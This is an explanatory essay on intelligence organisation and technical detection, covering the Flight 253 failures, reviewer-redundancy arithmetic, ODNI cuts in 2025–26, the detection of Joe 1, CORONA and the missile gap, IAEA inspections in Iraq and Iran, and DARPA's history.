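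The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the Attempted Terrorist Attack on Northwest Airlines Flight 253* (2010) lists 14 points of failure. The State Department did not revoke the bomber's visa, though a more flexible search of its own database would probably have found it. Embassy officials recommended him for the No Fly List, but staff at CIA headquarters and in the National Counterterrorism Center's watch-list office decided that the evidence justified only an entry in a general database, which did not bar him from flying. The CIA sent out a key report only after the attack. An FBI analyst could not open relevant files because her computer profile was set up wrongly. The NSA did not pursue some opportunities to collect more intelligence.

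The committee was harshest about the NCTC, whose analysts had "the responsibility and the capability" to connect the reports. The centre's watch-list office processed the names it received and did no further research on them. Its intelligence directorate was short of staff, and nobody there had the job of following every threat to the United States from al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen. Like their colleagues at the CIA and the NSA, the analysts were concentrating on attacks inside Yemen. The centre told the committee that "no one entity" had sole responsibility for connecting such reports. Two Republican members, Saxby Chambliss and Richard Burr, replied in a separate statement that Congress had created the centre to take that responsibility.

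The White House focused less on the centre. Its preliminary review, released in January 2010, found human errors and systematic breakdowns. The main failure, it said, was that analysts across the government did not connect the separate pieces of information.

Blair defended the reforms by telling Congress that the agencies had failed to collect or share intelligence in 2001, whereas in 2009 they had failed "to connect, integrate, and understand the intelligence we had." Chambliss and Burr disagreed, and the unsent CIA report and the locked-out FBI analyst support them. Yet they conceded his main point by stating that both the CIA and the NCTC had access to all the relevant reports, which was not true of the CIA and the FBI in 2001. Sharing had improved a good deal, which made it much easier to see the remaining weakness, that nobody had the job of following up.

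In September 2009 the NSA intercepted an email in which Najibullah Zazi, a man in Colorado, asked an al-Qaeda contact in Pakistan for help with bomb ingredients. It passed the lead to the FBI, whose agents followed him to New York and broke up a plan to bomb the subway. This kind of handover, from foreign intelligence to domestic police, had failed before 11 September 2001. Cases like this are the defenders' strongest evidence, though the NSA and the FBI appear from the record to deserve more credit than the director or the NCTC. The Senate committee also noted, as a caution to critics, that the reports on Abdulmutallab had sat among thousands of others, many of which described threats that looked more urgent at the time.

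### What a second reviewer adds

Chambliss and Burr wanted several agencies to look at the same material, so that one would catch what another missed, and they also wanted one agency to be in charge. Economic theory helps show when these two aims are compatible. Sah and Stiglitz (1985), in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*, compared two ways of organizing people who sometimes misjudge projects. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if every level approves it, while in a polyarchy one unit's approval is enough. Garicano and Posner (2005), in *Intelligence Failures*, applied this kind of economics to the disputes over 11 September and Iraq's weapons.

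Suppose that each of two reviewers flags 60 per cent of real threats and 10 per cent of harmless reports, and that their mistakes are independent. If both must flag a report for it to pass, 0.6 × 0.6, or 36 per cent, of real threats get through, as do 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 per cent, of harmless reports. If either one is enough, a real threat fails only when both miss it, which happens 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 per cent, of the time. So 84 per cent of real threats get through, as do 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19 per cent, of harmless reports. The last two columns apply these rates to 10,000 reports, of which ten are real threats.

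| Rule | Real threats passed on | False alarm rate | Threats caught out of 10 | False alarms from 9,990 harmless reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 60% | 10% | 6 | 999 |
| Both must agree | 36% | 1% | 3.6 | about 100 |
| Either is enough | 84% | 19% | 8.4 | about 1,900 |

The two-reviewer rules treat a report differently only when the reviewers disagree, so Sah and Stiglitz ask whether accepting those split decisions is worthwhile on average. Here, accepting them catches 4.8 more threats and adds about 1,800 false alarms, or roughly 375 for each extra threat. Either reviewer should be able to sound the warning if missing a threat does more than 375 times as much harm as chasing a false alarm; otherwise, both should have to agree. The ratio rises quickly as real threats become rarer, reaching about 37,500 false alarms for each extra threat when one report in 100,000 is real.

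"Centralise intelligence" can mean two things. Putting everyone's files in one place may improve each reviewer's judgement. If it raised each reviewer's catch rate from 60 to 70 per cent, a pair would catch 91 per cent of threats when either could issue a warning and 49 per cent when both had to agree, with no more false alarms. Making every warning pass through a central office moves the system towards the stricter rule, where both must agree. That would have helped with Iraq in 2002, when the agencies raised a false alarm, and hurt in 2001, when they missed a real attack. Congress passed the 2004 law with both failures in mind, although they call for opposite changes to the rule.

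The Detroit case involved both rules. The watch list worked like a hierarchy. Officers in Nigeria sent a warning, but reviewers in the United States stopped it, applying a standard that the committee thought too rigid. Connecting the reports worked like a polyarchy, since analysts at either the CIA or the NCTC could have done it alone. If two independent reviewers each catch 60 per cent of threats, both will miss about one in six, so a single miss is weak evidence against the arrangement. But these reviewers weren't independent, since both groups were looking at Yemen and struggling with poor search tools. If two reviewers always make the same mistakes, the pair still catches only 60 per cent under either rule.

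A second reviewer can even make things worse, because people who know that somebody else is checking may check less carefully. The NCTC's reply to the committee reads like a formal statement of that attitude. Suppose shared responsibility cut each reviewer's catch rate from 60 to 35 per cent. Under the looser rule, the two together would catch about 58 per cent of threats, slightly fewer than one reviewer who felt responsible. The figures are invented, but they give a reason to accept Chambliss and Burr's request for overlapping analysis with one office answerable for the result. *Why organizations fail* (Garicano and Rayo, 2015) separates failures of incentive from failures of information, and the simple calculation covers only the second.

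Adding more reviewers doesn't solve the problem either. An engineering theorem by Edward Moore and Claude Shannon shows how to build a fully reliable system from unreliable parts. But Sah (1991), in *Fallibility in Human Organizations*, points out that this requires an infinite number of parts, and that people also garble the information they pass to one another.

*The Organizational Design of Intelligence Failures* (McKee, 2007) challenges the idea that intelligence work consists of analysts sifting reports and sending them upwards. It argues that somebody must have a theory before anyone knows what to collect, and that the theory comes from the top, so analysis follows the leaders' assumptions however the agencies are organised. If this is right, reviewers in separate agencies tend to make the same mistakes because they serve the same president. The focus on Yemen in 2009 fits this argument,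 though it might just as easily have come from the reports themselves, which contained plenty about Yemen.

### The director's office since 2025

The purpose of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) was still unsettled after its first two decades, and since 2025 the Trump administration has cut the office roughly in half. In August 2025 the director, Tulsi Gabbard, announced that she would reduce the staff from about 2,000 that February to about 1,300. ODNI expected to save $700 million a year, according to CBS News' *Gabbard cutting Director of National Intelligence staff by roughly 40%*, out of more than $100 billion for all the intelligence agencies. In a fact sheet, ODNI argued that it had grown bloated and taken on tasks outside its mandate.

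Gabbard left in June 2026. President Trump replaced her for some weeks with Bill Pulte, a housing regulator with no background in national security, and told him to start cutting staff. By late July the office was little more than half its size at the start of Trump's second term, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. intelligence agency quietly cut about 200 jobs since June 1* (2026). The article relied on congressional aides because the exact number is secret.

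The cuts were fast partly because the office was originally designed to borrow much of its staff from the CIA and other agencies, so a director could shrink it by sending people back. CBS News' *ODNI under Pulte fires 6 staff, sends 45 back to home agencies* (2026) reported that Pulte fired six people and returned 45 to their agencies in his first week. Borrowing staff had made the office quick to assemble and given it people who knew the agencies, but it also meant that a director could take the office apart without a new law or many redundancies.

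The cuts have serious defenders. *Trump's new intelligence chief takes over an office in turmoil* (Lillis, Holmes and colleagues, CNN, July 2026) reports broad agreement in both parties that the office had become too large. Mike Casey, a former head of its counterintelligence centre, agreed that parts had grown too big but complained that officials had "just fired people" without rethinking the work. The NCTC had largely escaped the cuts by July, although Curlee and Feinberg cite a report that Pulte had asked for a list of about 300 people there who could be dismissed.

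The National Intelligence Council suffered far more. About 20 of its people left or lost their posts, including the senior officers for Russia, China and Europe, and one official told CNN that it was severely understaffed. This is an odd place to save money, because no single agency can write a joint judgement for all of them. Gabbard had already removed the council's acting head in 2025, after its analysts contradicted the administration's case about a Venezuelan gang. A coordinator who controls the joint estimate can improve it, but a president may then need to pressure only one person to influence it.

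Curlee and Feinberg write that members of Congress let Section 702, a major surveillance law, expire in 2026 because they did not trust the director, Pulte, with it. The NSA had used that law to collect Zazi's email.

Meanwhile, CIA director John Ratcliffe had become the president's main adviser on intelligence. When he and Pulte argued over how much of some documents to release, Pulte gave way. His role is close to that of the CIA director before 2004, except that Ratcliffe has no formal authority over the other agencies.

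Jay Clayton, a lawyer and former federal prosecutor, was sworn in as Director of National Intelligence on 3 August (ODNI, *Jay Clayton Sworn In As Director Of National Intelligence*, 2026). According to a New York Times report relayed in *Secret Chaos Inside Trump's Spy Agency Exposed* (Palmer, 2026), by October he was trying to return his office to coordinating the 18 intelligence agencies and was cancelling his predecessors' projects, including a private dining room and a team declassifying old files.

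The White House also put him in charge of its AI policy in October (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*), and in November it chose him to run its cyber office until the Senate decides on a permanent head (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office*). The extra posts could help him, since directors have always depended more on the president's confidence than on their legal powers. But he now has three jobs, and about half the staff his predecessors had for the director's job alone.

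## Building instruments that detect what others are doing

Intelligence analysts can only interpret what somebody has collected, however their agencies are organized. Informants may lie or know little, and governments hide their most important work. Some of the most useful intelligence since 1945 has therefore come from physical evidence, such as radioactive dust, photographs of launch pads and specks of uranium on a laboratory wall.

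### Catching the first Soviet test

In September 1947 Eisenhower, then the Army's chief of staff, gave the order that led to the air force's detection system, but the order provided no money. Northrup and Rock describe what happened next in *The Detection of Joe 1* (1966), a history they wrote for the CIA's classified journal. "Joe 1" was the American nickname for the first Soviet bomb. Doyle Northrup had been the detection office's technical director, so he had reasons to make it look good, but the scientific reports that Burr describes match his account on the main steps.

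The office tested its methods on American bombs in the Pacific in the spring of 1948. Planes carrying filter papers collected debris well, and weather observations showed where the wind would carry Soviet debris over the ocean. Tracerlab, a private Boston company, was able to analyse the samples. Weather planes, which already flew suitable routes, then began carrying the filters. The Navy collected rainwater, and other agencies listened for sound waves and earth tremors.

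Bomb debris contains fission products, the radioactive fragments of split uranium or plutonium atoms. They decay at different, known rates, so chemists can use them to date an explosion. Barium-140 loses half its radioactivity in about 13 days, while zirconium-95 takes about 64. Twenty days after an explosion, roughly a third of the barium and four-fifths of the zirconium remain, so the ratio of barium to zirconium has fallen to a little over 40 per cent of its starting value. A chemist who knows the starting ratio can measure the current one and calculate the date.

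A filter from the flight of 3 September 1949 registered 85 radioactive counts a minute, above the alarm level of 50 that the office had set for aircraft filters a month earlier. The previous level was 100, but a second filter from the same plane read 153, so the old rule would also have caught the debris. The alert was the system's 112th, and all the earlier ones had natural causes. The staff still investigated, because their procedure was to treat every alert as a possible bomb until they could explain it some other way. A chart from Friday's intelligence briefing gave 1951 as the earliest possible year for a Soviet test and 1953 as the most likely.

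Over the next two weeks the Air Force flew 92 special missions and collected more than 500 radioactive samples. Washington alerted the British, whose planes found debris north of Scotland. The next routine British flight was not due until 14 September and might have missed the debris. Tracerlab and the Los Alamos weapons laboratory analysed samples separately and reached the same conclusion, and rainwater from Alaska and Washington supported it. The debris also contained neptunium-239, which forms when ordinary uranium absorbs neutrons. Together with the other evidence, this pointed to a plutonium bomb inside a uranium shell. Weather analysts traced the path of the air backwards and placed the explosion in Asia in the last days of August.

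On 9 September Hillenkoetter told Truman about "an abnormal radio-active contamination"; Hillenkoetter's first hypothesis was an atomic explosion in Asia (Burr, 2019, *National Security Archive Publishes New Documents on the First Soviet Nuclear Test*). Vannevar Bush, who had directed American wartime science, then led a panel that checked the findings and endorsed them on 20 September. Truman's staff considered waiting a few more days for a fuller analysis, but they learned by telephone that a rumour had reached the news wires, and Truman made his announcement on 23 September.

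Meanwhile, the system nearly lost its funding. The office asked for $30 million for the 1949 budget year, and the Pentagon's research board cut the request to $6 million. By 16 September 1949, when laboratories already had the Soviet debris, the board had also approved a study panel's advice to end the programme's research and cut its budget below what the office had already committed. The board's chairman reversed the order only when he learned what the office had found.

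The board's atomic energy committee, under Robert Oppenheimer, had rightly favoured air sampling and seen little promise in listening for distant explosions. The sound and earthquake stations contributed nothing at first, but a later search of the sound records found faint signals at two stations, which established the time and place of the test.

The July 1948 forecast, which gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a first Soviet bomb, looks poor by comparison. In the *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, Hillenkoetter admitted that his analysts still had to project Soviet progress from American, British and Canadian experience. The forecasts had become more confident since 1946, when, according to Steury, the CIA's analysts said only that the Soviet Union would probably have a bomb between 1950 and 1953.

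If the Air Force had waited for forecasters to become worried, nobody could have detected the test in time. Northrup and Rock note that the network was running about two years before the earliest date anyone expected a test. Strauss had seen the system as insurance, which makes sense even when the danger seems distant, so a forecast is a bad guide to how much to spend on the instrument that will check it.

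### How cameras ended the missile gap

The Soviet missile test of August 1957 and the launch of Sputnik two months later set off a long argument about how many intercontinental missiles the Soviet Union would soon have. In November 1957, American intelligence agencies forecast 500 by the end of 1962, or a year earlier if the Soviets made an all-out effort. Eisenhower's critics, including Senator John F. Kennedy, warned of a "missile gap" that would leave American bombers open to a surprise attack.

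There was little evidence for the figure of 500. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection about the episode edited by Bird and Bird, reprints a chapter in which the journalist Fred Kaplan traces the number to an earlier scare about bombers. The Air Force had assumed that a Moscow factory built its Bison bombers in batches of ten. CIA economists studied photographs of the planes and found tail numbers ending in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but never in 15 to 19. The factory was building them in fives, and half of the supposed bombers did not exist. By Kaplan's account, the Air Force then moved its figure of 500 from bombers to missiles.

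The table compares two later forecasts with the number of launchers the Soviet Union had actually deployed, which CIA analysts worked out afterwards.

| Date | Agencies' forecast, February 1960 | Air Force's own forecast, February 1960 | Agencies' estimate, September 1961 | Actual launchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 35 | 35 | – | 4 |
| Mid-1961 | 140–200 | 185 | 10–25 (at the time of writing) | 4 |
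| Mid-1962 | 250–350 | 385 | – | 38 |
| Mid-1963 | 350–450 | 640 | 75–125 | 91 |

The U-2, which Eisenhower had approved on the advice of a panel of scientists led by James Killian, began flying over the Soviet Union in 1956. In August 1957 it photographed the missile test range at Tyuratam, in Kazakhstan. But it could not settle the argument about the number of missiles, because ruling them out meant searching an enormous country, and 24 flights had covered only part of it. Still, there were signs that the forecasts were too high. By mid-1958 the CIA had counted only six tests of intercontinental missiles, while an American manufacturer estimated that a missile needed at least twenty tests before it was ready for use. In 1960 a committee reviewed about 95 suspected launch sites and could confirm only the test range.

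Air Force intelligence officers answered that the cameras had missed something. Some officers at its bomber command said the missiles were inside barn silos and medieval monasteries. The Air Force stood to gain a larger missile force if the threat was large, and it did not show the committee its own list of suspected sites until the chairman, himself an Air Force colonel, formally asked for it. The Army and the Navy also had a budget motive, because they competed with the Air Force for money. Their forecasts were the lowest and the most accurate, but few people at the CIA or the Air Force took them seriously. The Navy's head of intelligence also hurt its credibility by refusing for years to believe that the Soviets had exploded an atomic bomb.

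Eisenhower stopped the U-2 flights for sixteen months because of Soviet protests and hopes for arms control. On 1 May 1960 the Soviet Union shot down a U-2 flown by Francis Gary Powers, which ended the flights over its territory. Powers had been heading for Plesetsk and Yur'ya, where his photographs would have identified launch sites.

The answer came instead from CORONA, a satellite program that the CIA and the Air Force ran in secret. Its satellites took photographs from orbit and dropped the film back to earth. It first succeeded on its fourteenth attempt, in August 1960, and that one mission produced more usable coverage of the Soviet Union than all the U-2 flights together. The pictures were much less sharp than the U-2's, but analysts knew from the test range what a launch site looked like, and by the summer of 1961 they were finding real ones.

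*Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, an estimate dated 21 September 1961 that the State Department later published, put the current Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers. The agencies judged that they had good coverage of more than half the areas where missiles were most likely to be, and they had found five confirmed or possible complexes. A much larger force would probably have produced more sightings. If the Soviets had built 200 launchers in groups of eight and scattered the 25 complexes at random, cameras covering half the area would have found about twelve, and the chance of finding five or fewer would have been about one in 500. Any single complex still had an even chance of escaping the cameras, so the agencies set the top of their range at 25 launchers to allow for a few missed complexes.

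Two years later the agencies concluded that the Soviets had deployed their first intercontinental missile on only four launchers, at one complex (*Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack*, 1963). The September 1961 estimate was therefore still too high, but only by a few launchers, when the error had previously been more than a hundred. Its forecast for mid-1963 was very good. The Air Force still dissented from the 1961 estimate, putting the force at about 50 at the time and about 250 by mid-1963.

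CORONA deserves only part of the credit. Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, said in the spring of 1961 that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was bluffing, and signals from missile tests showed that Soviet engineers were moving to a newer design. Analysts were cautious about Penkovskiy's account at first, and photographs made it much easier to believe. Besides lowering estimates of the threat, the photographs confirmed that the Soviets had some 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them within reach of Western Europe.

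CORONA settled the missile gap argument, but it came late. Eisenhower approved it only in February 1958, after the first forecast of 500 missiles, so the forecasts went unchecked for more than three years. Secrecy also limited who could learn from the U-2's photographs. When Senator Stuart Symington, a former Air Force secretary, told Eisenhower in August 1958 that the intelligence was wrong, the president could not tell him about them. In January 1960 the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, defended lower forecasts before hostile senators under the same restriction. The public learned of the revised figures in September 1961 through a leak to Joseph Alsop, a columnist who had done much to promote the idea of a missile gap.

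### Iraq and the building next door

When a country collects evidence with its own spy planes or satellites, other governments have to take its word for what the evidence shows. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a UN-linked body in Vienna, gives its members a shared source of evidence. Its "safeguards" check that countries without nuclear weapons are not diverting nuclear material to make them. Until the 1990s, its inspectors mostly did accounting. Governments declared what nuclear material they had and where they kept it, and inspectors visited those places to compare the stocks with the records.

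Iraq accepted these inspections while building a secret weapons programme designed to avoid them. Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues (2010), in *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional*, write that some of the work took place in buildings next to those that inspectors visited. The inspectors had no authority to enter those buildings. In *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*, the US Congressional Research Service says annual inspections had left the programme "virtually undetected".

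Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War gave inspectors much stronger powers, which they combined with outside information to find a secret enrichment programme. IAEA teams working with UNSCOM could demand access almost anywhere, and other governments gave them leads from satellite photographs. One lead took them to an army barracks where Iraq was hiding equipment from the programme. Iraqi officials obstructed the inspectors, and the IAEA's director general flew to Baghdad. On 7 July 1991 Iraq admitted to enrichment work that it had never declared.

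The IAEA's member governments then had to decide how much of this power inspectors should have in countries that had not lost a war. In 1993 the agency began a review called Programme 93+2. According to Australia's foreign ministry, DFAT, by 1995 the IAEA's governing board had endorsed unannounced inspections and environmental sampling, both of which existing agreements already allowed.

Sampling works because handling nuclear material leaves dust. Inspectors wipe walls, machines and floors with cotton cloths, and laboratories search the cloths for particles too small to see. In natural uranium about 0.7 per cent of the atoms are uranium-235, the kind that sustains a chain reaction. Power reactors usually need 3 to 5 per cent and weapons about 90. If a plant's owners say they enrich only to 5 per cent and a particle contains 60, they have to explain the difference. The method had already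 proved useful in North Korea in 1992, when samples indicated that the country had separated plutonium more often than it had declared.

Other changes needed new legal authority, and on 15 May 1997 the board approved the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that each country can sign in addition to its existing one. Signatories must tell the IAEA much more, including about their trade in specialised nuclear equipment. Inspectors can visit places the country has not declared, usually with 24 hours' notice, and can take samples there. Countries must also give inspectors multiple-entry visas, so that officials cannot delay an inspection through paperwork. Before 1997 inspectors could check whether a country's declaration was correct, and a protocol lets them also check whether it is complete.

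The protocol is voluntary, however, and a government that plans to cheat has the strongest reason not to sign. By October 2017, 148 countries had signed and 129 had brought their protocols into force, according to the Congressional Research Service (2017), which is impressive for an agreement that lets foreign inspectors in at short notice.

### Iran and the limits of consent

Iran signed a protocol in 2003 but never ratified it. It applied the protocol voluntarily until 2006, and again from 2016 under its nuclear deal with six powers. During the negotiations, the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, warned that inspectors would lose access without a deal. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran stopped applying the protocol in February 2021.

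Inspectors kept visiting Iran's declared sites, and their instruments still worked there. In January 2023 samples from the underground plant at Fordow contained uranium particles enriched to 83.7 per cent, although Iran had declared a maximum of 60. The IAEA discovered this without relying on Iran's account. Iran called it an unintended fluctuation.

That ended in June 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed Iran's main enrichment plants. Further strikes hit nuclear sites in the war that began on 28 February 2026. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, reported from a November meeting of the IAEA's board that Iran had not let inspectors return to the plants bombed in June 2025. Western members accused Iran of "stonewalling". In the quarter before the meeting, inspectors visited only the undamaged power station at Bushehr, according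 to EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026).

The IAEA is also "increasingly concerned" about an enrichment plant at Isfahan, which Iran declared in 2025 but has not let the agency inspect (Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). Because it cannot check the declaration, the agency is worse off at Isfahan than it was at Iraq's declared sites in the 1980s, which it could inspect.

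Iran's envoy to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, argues that blaming Iran for the disruption confuses cause and effect and punishes the victim of the attacks (Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026). Press TV is Iranian state media, but he has a point about the order of events, since the bombing ended inspections that were producing useful evidence. His argument does not explain why Iran has kept inspectors out of the plant at Isfahan for so long, and it leaves the IAEA no better informed.

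The United States did not need Soviet permission to detect the Soviet nuclear test, because wind carried the debris over the Pacific, where a filter on a weather plane collected it. Inspectors can learn far more than they could from such a filter, down to the enrichment level of a single particle, but only while the host government lets them in. Government testers who rely on AI companies for early access to their models also depend on continued permission.

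### Sound evidence and wrong conclusions

In all of these successes, the evidence did not depend on the word of the government being watched. That independence seems to matter most, because the failures followed when it was missing, as in Iraq before 1991 and Iran after 2025. Building early also helped. The Air Force's filters were in place before the first Soviet test, while CORONA arrived after the missile gap had already shaped American politics. But these are only a few cases, many other factors were involved, and independent evidence has also failed to change minds.

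The CIA had excellent physical evidence about the Soviet bomb in 1947. According to Steury, an informant at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, reported that the plant was making 30 tons of very pure calcium a month. The whole United States made 3 to 5. Calcium that pure is used to extract uranium metal from ore, and nobody could think of a non-nuclear use for so much of it. Shipping papers showed rail cars of it leaving for a uranium plant near Moscow. Wartime aerial photographs supported the informant's figures, and CIA tests confirmed that the calcium was suitable. The shipments implied that the Soviets could be making as much as 60 tons of uranium metal a month.

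The analysts discounted it because geological surveys from before the war indicated that the Soviet Union had too little uranium ore for such a programme. The Soviets were mining usable deposits in the Urals that Western analysts did not know about.

The calcium was arguably as hard to explain away as the dust on the filter, though it was less direct evidence, since it showed that the Soviets were making uranium metal but not when they would have a bomb. The two kinds of evidence also went to very different readers. Someone has to be responsible for interpreting such evidence and must decide beforehand what would count as an alarm. The Air Force had one office whose only job was to find foreign tests, with an alarm level set in advance and an order to assume the worst until it could rule that out. The CIA's Office of Reports and Estimates wrote about 80 estimates between 1946 and 1949, none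 of them devoted to the Soviet bomb. Its analysts fitted each new report into what they already believed, and no rule told them how much calcium would be enough to change the forecast.

A government can dismiss a competent agency's clear finding because of the agency's older reputation. IAEA inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 with the right to go anywhere and with sampling methods that their predecessors had lacked. On 7 March 2003 the agency's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the UN Security Council that they had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. Iraq had not revived it, but nine days later Vice President Dick Cheney dismissed the finding on television, saying that the agency had consistently missed what Saddam Hussein was doing. The invasion began within the week.

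## Funding research to get there first

Filters, cameras and inspectors can only find technology that already exists. After Sputnik, the US government also funded research that might produce the next surprise, so that it would reach new technologies before its rivals. The agency it created for this, the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), opened on 7 February 1958, four months after the launch. The Pentagon added "Defense" to the name in 1972, making it DARPA. Few other institutions founded after a technological surprise have been copied as often.

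### An agency that lost its first job

Neil McElroy, who became defence secretary five days after Sputnik, wanted ARPA mainly to stop the Army, Navy and Air Force from competing over space and missile defence. The services saw the agency as a threat to their future missions and fought it. In a compromise, ARPA agreed to stay small, use the services' contracting offices and build no laboratories of its own. Its small size and lack of laboratories, which admirers now list among the reasons for its success, began partly as concessions to its opponents.

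ARPA started with $520 million, and its first assignments were space, missile defence and the detection of nuclear tests. Eisenhower wanted a civilian agency to run the space programme, and NASA opened in October 1958. ARPA's first director, Roy Johnson, a business executive, tried and failed to keep a role in space. By 1960 nearly all the space work had gone to NASA or back to the military services, and about half the staff had left. The budget soon fell below $200 million. Herbert York, the agency's first chief scientist, thought losing the space work was lucky. Van Atta's *Fifty Years of Innovation and Discovery* quotes him as saying that it "left room for all the other things" that ARPA did later, including the Internet.

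In 1961 Jack Ruina, the first scientist to run the agency, started smaller programmes in materials, computing and behavioural science. Windham and Van Atta's *Introduction* to a book on the agency describes the programmes' general purpose as "preventing technological surprise". Missile defence still took 40 to 50 per cent of the budget, which gave the small programmes some protection. Robert Sproull, director from 1963 to 1965, put a little basic research money into almost every project. The surprise he had in mind was the Soviets building a laser before Americans knew lasers existed. He thought an agency in close touch with the best researchers had a fair chance of preventing that, provided its budget was large enough to absorb repeated mistakes.

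Other directors doubted that ARPA could or should do this. Ruina thought the idea of surprise was a fantasy, because a rival might surprise you with an experiment but never with a finished weapon. Eberhardt Rechtin, director from 1967 to 1970, estimated that a new weapon takes three to ten years to become effective, which leaves time to respond. Their argument is convincing for military hardware but less so for Sputnik, which was only an experiment and changed American politics within days.

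By the mid-1960s the Vietnam War was cutting into research budgets, and in 1965 the deputy defence secretary, Cyrus Vance, came to favour abolishing the agency. John Foster, the Pentagon's research chief, instead moved missile defence to the Army and pushed ARPA towards projects that the services would use. By the early 1970s the agency had about 40 modest projects, a budget of about $200 million and much less room for the mistakes that Sproull considered necessary.

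### How each part works and fails

DARPA today has about 100 programme managers, hired for three to five years each. A manager proposes a programme, persuades an office director and the agency's director to fund it, and then chooses the research teams. A typical programme costs tens of millions of dollars, lasts three to five years and pays several teams to try different approaches.

Having few layers of approval protects unusual ideas. A committee that requires every member's consent works like the hierarchy in Sah and Stiglitz's model, in that it rejects more bad projects but also more good ones. In research, that is a bad tradeoff if one success can make up for many failures. Charles Herzfeld, a former ARPA director, told a Department of Defense interviewer that the director's signature was "a powerful and wondrous thing". But with so few approvals, there may be nobody to stop a foolish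 idea.

The power to stop projects lets a manager afford more risky ones. Suppose, as an invented example, that a manager has $30 million, a complete project costs $5 million, and one project in ten succeeds. Paying for six projects to the end gives a 47 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9⁶). If the first year costs $1 million and exposes half the projects as hopeless, the manager can drop those. The average cost then falls to $3 million, the same money starts about ten projects, and the chance of at least one success rises to 65 per cent (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Managers need measurable milestones to tell which projects to drop, which helps explain why Renaissance Philanthropy's *Internationale benchmark van gecoördineerde onderzoeksprogramma's* (2026), a comparison of six such agencies for the Dutch government, puts so much weight on them.

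ARPA's managers were much better at starting projects than at stopping them. Adding money to an existing contract was the easiest way to spend a budget before it lapsed, and some research groups had support for more than a decade. Reports piled up unread. When the agency feared a congressional inquiry in the early 1970s, it had to judge more than $1 billion of missile defence research in two days, mostly by intuition.

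Short terms bring in managers with fresh technical knowledge and no career to protect inside the agency, but few of them see the results of what they start. ARPA's behavioural science office planned to fund a set of research centres for two to five years and then keep only the good ones. The people who made that plan had left by the time anyone should have compared the centres.

Because DARPA has no laboratories, it can leave a field without laying off scientists or finding a new use for a building. The drawback is that it depends on outsiders to do the research and, often, to judge its quality.

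Working closely with a defence customer gives researchers a potential buyer, but it is hard to judge how close the relationship should be. If the customer isn't interested, a working idea may never get from demonstration to purchase, a gap that people in the field call the "valley of death". Drones took over a decade to cross it, even with special attention from the defence secretary's office. By contrast, the Army moved too quickly to procurement with Future Combat Systems, a plan from the late 1990s to replace tanks with a network of robots and sensors. It spent roughly $20 billion and got almost nothing before the defence secretary cancelled the programme in 2009.

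### Project AGILE

William Godel, ARPA's deputy director, began Project AGILE in 1961 to help South Vietnam fight its insurgency. DARPA's *Project Agile* web page lists work on flamethrowers, rations, defoliation, psychological warfare and the rifle that became the M-16. The rifle lasted, but much of the rest was a disaster, including chemical defoliants such as Agent Orange and a scheme for resettling peasants in guarded "strategic hamlets". According to a Business Standard review of Sharon Weinberger's history of DARPA, the agency also paid for a plan to control villages through mass hypnosis, one of several ideas she calls "completely screwball".

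AGILE had most of the features people praise in DARPA. Godel was a forceful manager with few superiors to satisfy, he could move money quickly, and his customers were in the same country as his test centre. *Histories of an Innovation Icon*, an Issues in Science and Technology review of Weinberger's book and another, describes a programme with little oversight that ran "amok". The directors above Godel knew little of what he was doing, partly because it was secret, and some tolerated the programme despite their doubts because they thought somebody had to work on the problem.

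The lack of outside checks seems to matter most. ARPA gave similar freedom to J. C. R. Licklider, who ran its computing office from 1962, but he funded research in universities, where other researchers could use the results and see whether they worked. Almost nobody outside AGILE could check its studies of Vietnamese villagers. IARPA, the intelligence agencies' version of DARPA, has since made independent testing a standard part of its programmes.

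Steven Lukasik, DARPA's director in the early 1970s, considered AGILE an embarrassment and closed it. DARPA went back to a war zone about 35 years later, when it sent more than 100 people in and out of Afghanistan for Nexus 7, a project to analyse data on the insurgency. The project may have succeeded technically, but it had little effect on the war.

### Four successes

ARPA's nuclear test detection programme, VELA, had perhaps the clearest result. Its satellites, first launched in 1963, soon showed they could detect nuclear explosions in the atmosphere and in space, so the United States could monitor that year's treaty banning such tests. VELA's research on detecting underground tests also transformed seismology. But the president had assigned the problem to ARPA, with a large budget and an obvious measure of success. VELA is therefore good evidence for funding work on a defined problem,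 but much weaker evidence for letting programme managers choose which problems to work on.

The ARPANET, the computer network that led to the Internet, is better evidence for giving research managers free choice. After the Cuban missile crisis, the Pentagon wanted help with command and control. Licklider saw this as part of the larger problem of how people and computers could think together, and he funded interactive computing at universities across the United States. Few committees looking for a better command system would have approved this research.

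In the 1970s DARPA paid for studies of how the Soviet Union and its allies might attack Western Europe. The studies suggested a need for stealth aircraft, which radar could barely see, and DARPA developed a prototype called Have Blue. Malcolm Currie, the Pentagon's research chief, had to persuade the Air Force to commit to it. His successor, William Perry, closely supervised Lockheed and the Air Force as they turned the prototype into the F-117A in four years. DARPA deserves credit for the idea and the demonstration, but without senior officials to push it, stealth could easily have ended up like the early drones.

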